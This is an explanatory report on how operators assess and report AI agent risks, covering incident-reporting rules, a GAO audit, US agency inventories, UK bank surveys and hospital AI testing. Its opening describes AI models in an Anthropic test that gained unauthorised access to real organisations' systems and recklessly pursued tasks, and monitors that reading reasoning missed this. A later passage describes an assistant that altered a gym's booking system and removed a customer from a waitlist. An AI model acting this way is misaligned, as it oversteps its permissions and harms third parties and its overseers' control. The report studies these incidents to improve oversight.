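Anthropic wrongly assumed that its test environments had no internet connection. It told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing company had left the connection open. During the tests, the models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of several organisations. Anthropic later acknowledged that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the set-up of the test environment.

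Anthropic discovered the first three incidents by searching 141,006 past test runs. It began the search on 23 July, stopped its cybersecurity tests that day and had found all three incidents by the next. On 27 July it notified two of the affected organisations, neither of which had noticed anything. It still had not managed to reach the third when it published its account on 30 July. The search and disclosure were quick, but the earliest incident dated from April and had gone undetected for about three months.

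The first search was also incomplete. In August, Anthropic found more test runs with internet access, including a fourth incident, which dated from January. It then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as severe. A hospital that searches its logs after an incident should also check which logs the search leaves out.

Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it had called them closer to operational failures than alignment failures, partly because the models' written reasoning described the real internet as a simulation. In September it concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had recklessly pursued their tasks. Its pre-release checks had not indicated a risk of misbehaviour this severe. In a later re-creation of one incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and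 two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The re-creation was a simulation, so these rates may not apply to live systems.

Anthropic's response is an example of going back a stage. It paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, and briefly paused its own. It resumed the tests under new conditions, including a check before each test that the environment is sealed, explicit limits in the instructions, and live monitoring that can end a run.

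When Anthropic tested its new monitors on past incidents, those that run live reliably caught the behaviour. Those that read a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led the monitor to treat the situation as unreal. A hospital should therefore check its agent's actions against independent evidence, such as the original lab result, rather than rely on the agent's explanation.

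### Who has to report an agent's mistake

Most incident-reporting rules predate AI agents and apply when there is a security failure, a disrupted service or a serious injury. These four examples show what they cover.

| Area | What triggers a report | Time limit | Harm from an agent without a breach or outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance: US banks | An event harms a computer system or its data and seriously disrupts the bank | 36 hours | Usually not covered |
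| Health: US hospitals using medical devices | A device may have contributed to a death or serious injury | 10 working days | Covered if the agent is legally a device |
| Government: US federal agencies | An event may compromise the security of a federal system or its information | 1 hour | A wrong benefit decision is usually not covered |
| Infrastructure: EU energy, water and other essential services | An event compromises data or services and causes severe disruption, large losses or considerable damage to others | 24 hours for an early warning | Sometimes covered |

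The difficult cases depend on what "integrity" means. Security rules generally protect the confidentiality, availability and integrity of data, and data has integrity if nobody has improperly altered it. If an agent has permission to edit a record and enters something false, one lawyer might call that a loss of integrity and another an ordinary mistake. Even if it counts as a loss of integrity, the harm may be too small to require a report.

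A case from August 2026 shows the problem on a small scale. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) describes an AI assistant that altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse the change. The system kept running, and the harm was far below the thresholds in the table. If a hospital's agent removed a patient from a surgical waiting list in the same way, the patient could suffer serious harm without any outage.

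The EU's AI Act is broader. Once its rules for high-risk systems apply, developers will have to report serious incidents, generally within 15 days, and operators will have to tell the developer about any they find. Serious incidents include serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, whether or not there was a security failure. Developers could therefore have to report an agent that unlawfully refused people benefits. These rules would not require them to report incidents involving agents outside the high-risk category, or errors that a person caught in time.

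The hospital's internal rule should be broader than any of these. Staff could report every action by the agent that harmed a patient, or would have without intervention, and record whether the agent had permission to take it. The penicillin renewal would then count as an incident even if the patient threw the tablets away, and the hospital could fix the import schedule before a similar error harmed someone.

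## What audits and surveys show operators doing

The best evidence of how operators assess their AI systems comes from auditors who read the assessments. Surveys are weaker evidence because operators are describing their own work, and case studies are weaker still because operators also choose which work to describe. The most thorough published audit covers American infrastructure and examined assessments of whole sectors, not of single agents.

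### The audit of infrastructure assessments

In October 2023, a presidential order gave nine US federal agencies 90 days to assess the risks of AI in the infrastructure they help protect, such as power, water and banking. They submitted 17 assessments, covering 16 sectors and one subsector. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, compared all 17 with six criteria based on federal guidance.

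| Criterion | Fully met by | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Document the method | 15 of 17 | One of the other two omitted its sources and constraints |
| Identify how the sector uses AI | 17 of 17 | None |
| Identify the risks, including their likelihood and impact | 0 of 17 | Only one assessment gave likelihoods |
| Evaluate the level of risk | 0 of 17 | None measured both the magnitude of harm and its probability |
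| Identify ways to reduce the risks | 16 of 17 | One identified none |
| Match those measures to the risks | 0 of 17 | Seven did so partly and ten not at all |

Without estimates of likelihood, an agency would rank a water failure expected every ten years the same as an equally large one expected every 1,000 years, so it can't decide which risk to deal with first. GAO also says the agencies failed to match safeguards to risks because they hadn't determined the level of each risk.

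The agencies said that they had too little time and that data on AI in their sectors was scarce. A simpler cause was that most of them followed a Department of Homeland Security (DHS) template that didn't include likelihoods. They mostly filled in the template as given, so a better one might have improved many of the assessments at once. It would not have guaranteed good estimates. GAO checked whether each assessment contained the required parts, so an agency could have met its criteria with badly wrong likelihoods.

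DHS has corrected some of this. In August 2024 it issued a new template that asks for cross-sector risks, links safeguards to particular uses of AI and allows percentages or rankings. GAO found that the template still didn't fully cover likelihood or the level of risk. DHS agreed to fix the gaps and expected to finish by 31 March 2025. By February 2026 it had postponed that date to 31 March 2027 because the government had paused the underlying infrastructure policy for a review. GAO still listed its recommendation as open at that point.

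Even a perfect sector assessment would reveal little about how one power company examines an agent that schedules its repairs. GAO's audit is therefore strong evidence about the agencies' first attempt at these assessments, but it offers almost no evidence about how the companies that run the infrastructure assess their agents, which is largely unknown.

### Federal agencies after the April deadline

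The main evidence on the government's own AI systems comes from inventories that the agencies themselves publish. US agencies had until 3 April 2026 to apply a list of safety practices to each high-impact system, obtain a waiver or stop using the system. FedScoop asked 28 agencies about their progress and reported the results in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*.

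| Agency | Position soon after the deadline |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Completed the compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact systems, and retired or pulled back four others |
| Labor | Said it met the requirements; listed one high-impact system |
| NASA | Said its one high-impact system had the proper safeguards, but listed its monitoring plan and independent review as unfinished |
| State | Gave no information about an appeals process for either of its two remaining high-impact systems |
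| Environmental Protection Agency | Had one deployed high-impact system that didn't yet meet every requirement, and reclassified another as not high-impact |
| Energy | Reclassified both of its deployed high-impact systems |
| Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice, Homeland Security | Posted no updated inventory and didn't answer FedScoop |

NASA's entry shows why a published record is more useful than a spokesperson's assurance. Anyone could compare the agency's statement with its inventory and see that two items were incomplete. The Veterans Affairs entries are harder to judge because a completed field shows only that the department recorded something about a test or an impact assessment, not whether the test resembled real use.

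Waivers were rare, and most agencies didn't mention them. The Department of Energy used one to skip an independent review of a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, although the department didn't class the tool as high-impact.

Reclassification may matter more. The combined federal inventory for 2025 lists about 3,600 uses of AI, about 430 (12%) of them high-impact, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Agencies presumed another 110 to be high-impact but then decided they were not. Many said the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision, which it must be to count as high-impact. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution, who analysed the inventory, called that definition "extremely narrow".

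Some of the 110 decisions may well be right. The Energy Department's two reclassified systems were versions of Microsoft's Copilot, a general office assistant, and many uses would be harmless. But removing the label also ends the agency's duty to test, so an auditor with limited time should start with these cases.

Nobody can calculate a reliable completion rate from the inventory, because its 430 high-impact uses include pilots, retired systems and systems that agencies have not launched, and because several large departments had not updated their entries. The inventory also leaves out the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the previous administration's AI policy, told FedScoop that Veterans Affairs had published more detail about its risk management in 2024 than in 2025.

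### What British banks report

In October 2026, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat customers, published their fourth survey of AI, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). Banks, insurers, investment firms and others took part. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 196 firms responded and 105 completed the full version, which included detailed questions about agents. Of those 105, 80% had deployed agents, but few had given them much freedom.

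| What the agents do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Support people's decisions | 80% |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Act with some autonomy, but need a person's approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with little human involvement at the time | 2% |

A firm can appear in several rows. Software that only advises staff takes no action of its own, so the 80% probably includes many systems that are not agents in the stricter sense. The 2% amounts to about two firms. At most 9% of firms expected to have agents within a year that execute trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers.

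JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater, some of the largest trading firms, also do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report based on the *Financial Times*.

More firms had AI policies than reported checking their systems in use. In the full survey, 94% had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring, and the same was true of leakage testing and periodic reviews. At least four firms in ten therefore had a policy but did not report ongoing monitoring (94% − 50% = 44%).

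Outside suppliers provided 53% of the systems that firms considered highly material, up from 35% in 2024. Only 24% of firms said they understood third-party systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on suppliers' assurances, according to 凤凰网.

The firms reported all these figures themselves, and the regulators warn that the figures describe only the participants, not the whole industry. Firms with poor controls may also have been less willing to answer.

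The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) adds examples of good and poor practice from supervision, contact with the industry and the regulator's own AI testing programmes. Wraight's *Data Quality for AI Governance* (2026) summarises the FCA's findings as weak oversight, unclear accountability and gaps in monitoring. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports that lawyers expect the FCA to act on failings it has detected at more than 200 firms. These examples can't show what share of firms have a problem, but the gaps in monitoring match what firms admitted in the survey, which makes that finding more credible.

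### The methods banks use

Banks have long relied on validation, in which staff who didn't build a model test it before use and periodically afterwards. But in February 2026, industry participants told the Bank of England that generative and agentic systems were straining validation as these systems moved into core processes (Jakubowski, 2026, *BoE told ‘human-in-the-loop’ model is breaking down as AI scales*).

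The kind of AI that banks have to validate has changed quickly. In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most generative AI, made up 17% of uses. In another survey two years later, generative AI made up 56% of reported systems. The exact increase is uncertain because the surveys used different categories and covered different firms, but a validation team set up for credit models in 2024 now has very different work.

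Accounts from individual firms give more detail. BNY, for example, gives its agents separate logins and human managers, which makes it easier to limit an agent's access and to know who must answer for its mistakes. Singapore's MindForge consortium, which developed the toolkit that MAS published in March 2026, offers case studies from financial institutions. Such accounts can help a bank design a control, but firms rarely volunteer cases where a control failed, and a handful of examples can't show how common a practice is.

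The reported survey figures don't show how many banks use FMEA or STPA, estimate how likely each failure is, or plant errors to test their reviewers. A bank could report "ongoing monitoring" whether it tracked every override and reversed payment or had a manager look at a dashboard once a month.

Regulators are doing more of the visible work on cascades. In November, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee examined how agents at different institutions might respond to similar information and amplify market swings or shortages of cash, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). Firms also worry about system-wide risks. In the October survey, 57% rated the risk of criminals exploiting AI-related cyber threats at scale as currently high or severe, and 80% expected it to be high or severe within one to three years. These opinions don't show that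 any firm has traced how its own agents' errors would spread.

### Hospitals that test AI on their own patients

The best survey data in the four areas comes from American hospitals, but it mainly concerns predictive AI, software that estimates, for instance, a patient's risk of sepsis. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) uses a national survey that 2,253 hospitals answered in 2024, a response rate of 51%. Of the hospitals that answered the question about predictive AI, 71% used it connected to their electronic health records.

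The table gives the percentage of those hospitals that reported in the survey that they had evaluated most or all of their models on data from their own hospital or health system.

| Hospitals using predictive AI | Tested accuracy | Tested for bias | Monitored after launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 71% | 57% | 58% |
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Independent | 41% | 31% | 38% |
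| Large (400 beds or more) | 74% | 61% | 65% |
| Small (under 100 beds) | 65% | 52% | 53% |

Belonging to a hospital system made a much bigger difference than size, perhaps because a system can pay for one team of analysts and share it among many hospitals. The gap also widened from 2023 to 2024. Thorough testing for accuracy rose from 66% to 76% among system hospitals, while among independent ones it went from 44% to 41%. That small drop could easily be chance, but independent hospitals clearly didn't improve as system hospitals did.

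Hospitals with higher operating margins were more likely to test for bias, as were those able to develop models themselves, according to a University of Minnesota analysis of the 2023 survey, reported in Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals fall short evaluating AI biases, study suggests*. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that local testing was more common where hospitals used models to predict risks for inpatients than where they used them for outpatient follow-up.

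In 2024, 15% of hospitals using predictive AI didn't know whether anyone had tested its accuracy, and 21% didn't know whether anyone had tested it for bias, even though the survey asked for the person who knew most about the hospital's health IT to respond. Only about 3% said they had tested no models for accuracy. Three quarters named more than one group as accountable for evaluation, most often a special AI committee (66%) or department leaders (60%). For many hospitals without a recorded test, the problem may be that responsibility is spread too widely.

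The survey didn't ask how many of a model's errors staff catch, although the invented hospital's injury estimate depended heavily on that number. A real hospital could truthfully report that it had tested every model for accuracy without knowing how well its pharmacists catch the models' errors.

### Generative AI in hospitals

*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) used answers from 2,174 hospitals in the same 2024 survey. It found that 31.5% had a language model connected to their health records, for tasks such as drafting messages or writing up visits, and another 24.7% planned to have one within a year.

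The researchers compared this with how thoroughly hospitals tested their predictive models. They counted how many of three practices each hospital applied to most or all of its models: testing accuracy, testing for bias and monitoring after launch.

| Practices in place | Already used generative AI | Planned to within a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 19% |
| One | 61% | 18% |
| Two | 55% | 21% |
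| All three | 40% | 40% |

Hospitals with all three practices were less likely than those with one or two to be using generative AI already, and much more likely to be planning to use it. They may have been waiting until they could test it properly. Ownership could also explain the difference. For-profit hospitals tested their predictive models more than others did, and only 6.5% of them already used generative AI, while 51% planned to. A few large chains that happened to buy later could produce much of this pattern.

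The more worrying group is the 28% that used generative AI without any of the three practices in place for most of their predictive models. Everson and colleagues conclude that some hospitals are adopting these tools without complete safeguards. The survey didn't cover whether hospitals had tested the generative tools, and it predates the Utah prescription pilots.

There is much less evidence on hospital agents. In a November 2025 survey, health-care leaders called unsupervised AI risky in high-stakes clinical settings, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals hesitant to adopt fully autonomous AI*. But a vendor, Carta Healthcare, released the survey, which recorded opinions and did not test any systems. Better records may come from the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals. HIT Consultant (2026) reports that in June 2026 the commission launched a certification for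 the responsible use of AI, which would give hospitals an outside reviewer.

### The four areas compared

The table covers evidence on current practice, which may fall short of the rules. "Unknown" means none of the audits, inventories or surveys above contains the answer.

| Area | Usual method | Likelihood quantified? | Cascades examined? | Who reviews | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
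| Finance (UK) | Firm-wide policies and limits on what agents may do; about half of firms monitor systems in use | Unknown | By the Bank of England; unknown for firms | The firm, with some supervision by regulators | Moderate on policies and autonomy, weak on the quality of assessments |
| Health (US) | Tests of predictive models on local data | Model accuracy usually measured; rate of injuries unknown | Unknown | Hospital committees and department leaders | Good for predictive AI, weak for agents |
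| Government (US) | A list of required practices for each high-impact system | Unknown | Unknown | Mostly the agency itself | Moderate; public but incomplete records |
| Infrastructure (US) | Sector-wide assessments; operators' own methods unknown | In one of 17 sector assessments, and none measured the overall level of risk | The 2024 template asks about cross-sector risks; unknown for operators | Sector agencies and DHS, with an audit by GAO | Strong for the first sector assessments, very weak for single agents |

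The ratings in the last column are judgements. The rows also come from different countries and years, so the table can't show which area manages risk best. Finance might look worse than health only because nobody has asked banks whether they test their agents on local data.

A survey could fill most of the unknown cells in every area by asking operators the same four questions: how many tasks an agent performed last year, how many serious errors they found, what share of planted errors reviewers caught, and when they last held a drill without the agent. An operator could answer in minutes if it had run these checks and kept records, but not if it had only a policy.

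### Whether better assessment means fewer failures

None of these audits and surveys shows that operators with better assessments have fewer failures. GAO examined documents, the bank survey recorded practices, and neither hospital study counted injuries. The radiotherapy analyses described earlier also measured risk scores, not errors in patients.

Risk assessment probably helps somewhat, since a hospital that discovers its allergy records are imported only monthly can fix this before anyone is hurt. How much it helps is much less certain, and comparing operators' existing records could give the wrong answer. If two hospitals' agents each make 100 serious errors a year, and one hospital finds 60 by checking random samples while the other finds 15 by waiting for complaints, the more careful hospital will appear to have four times as many errors.

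Differences in resources could instead make testing look more effective than it is. Hospitals that belong to a health system test their models more, and they may also have more pharmacists and better records. If they had fewer injuries, testing might explain little of the difference.

A fairer study would take hospitals about to deploy the same agent, choose at random which ones get a full assessment first, and have outsiders count injuries in the same way at all of them. The number of hospitals needed depends on how much the assessment helps. If hospitals without it average four injuries a year, a one-year study would need about 12 hospitals in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a halving, at the usual standard of statistical significance. To detect a reduction of a fifth, it would need about 90 in each group. (These illustrative figures assume that injuries are independent and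 that the hospitals are otherwise alike, so a real study would need more.)

A regulator that is already phasing in a new requirement could run such a study cheaply by randomising the order in which hospitals have to comply. The study would still reveal nothing about the rarest failures. If each hospital has a 1-in-200 chance of a faulty update each year, 180 hospitals would have about one such event a year between them, too few to show whether the assessments made any difference.
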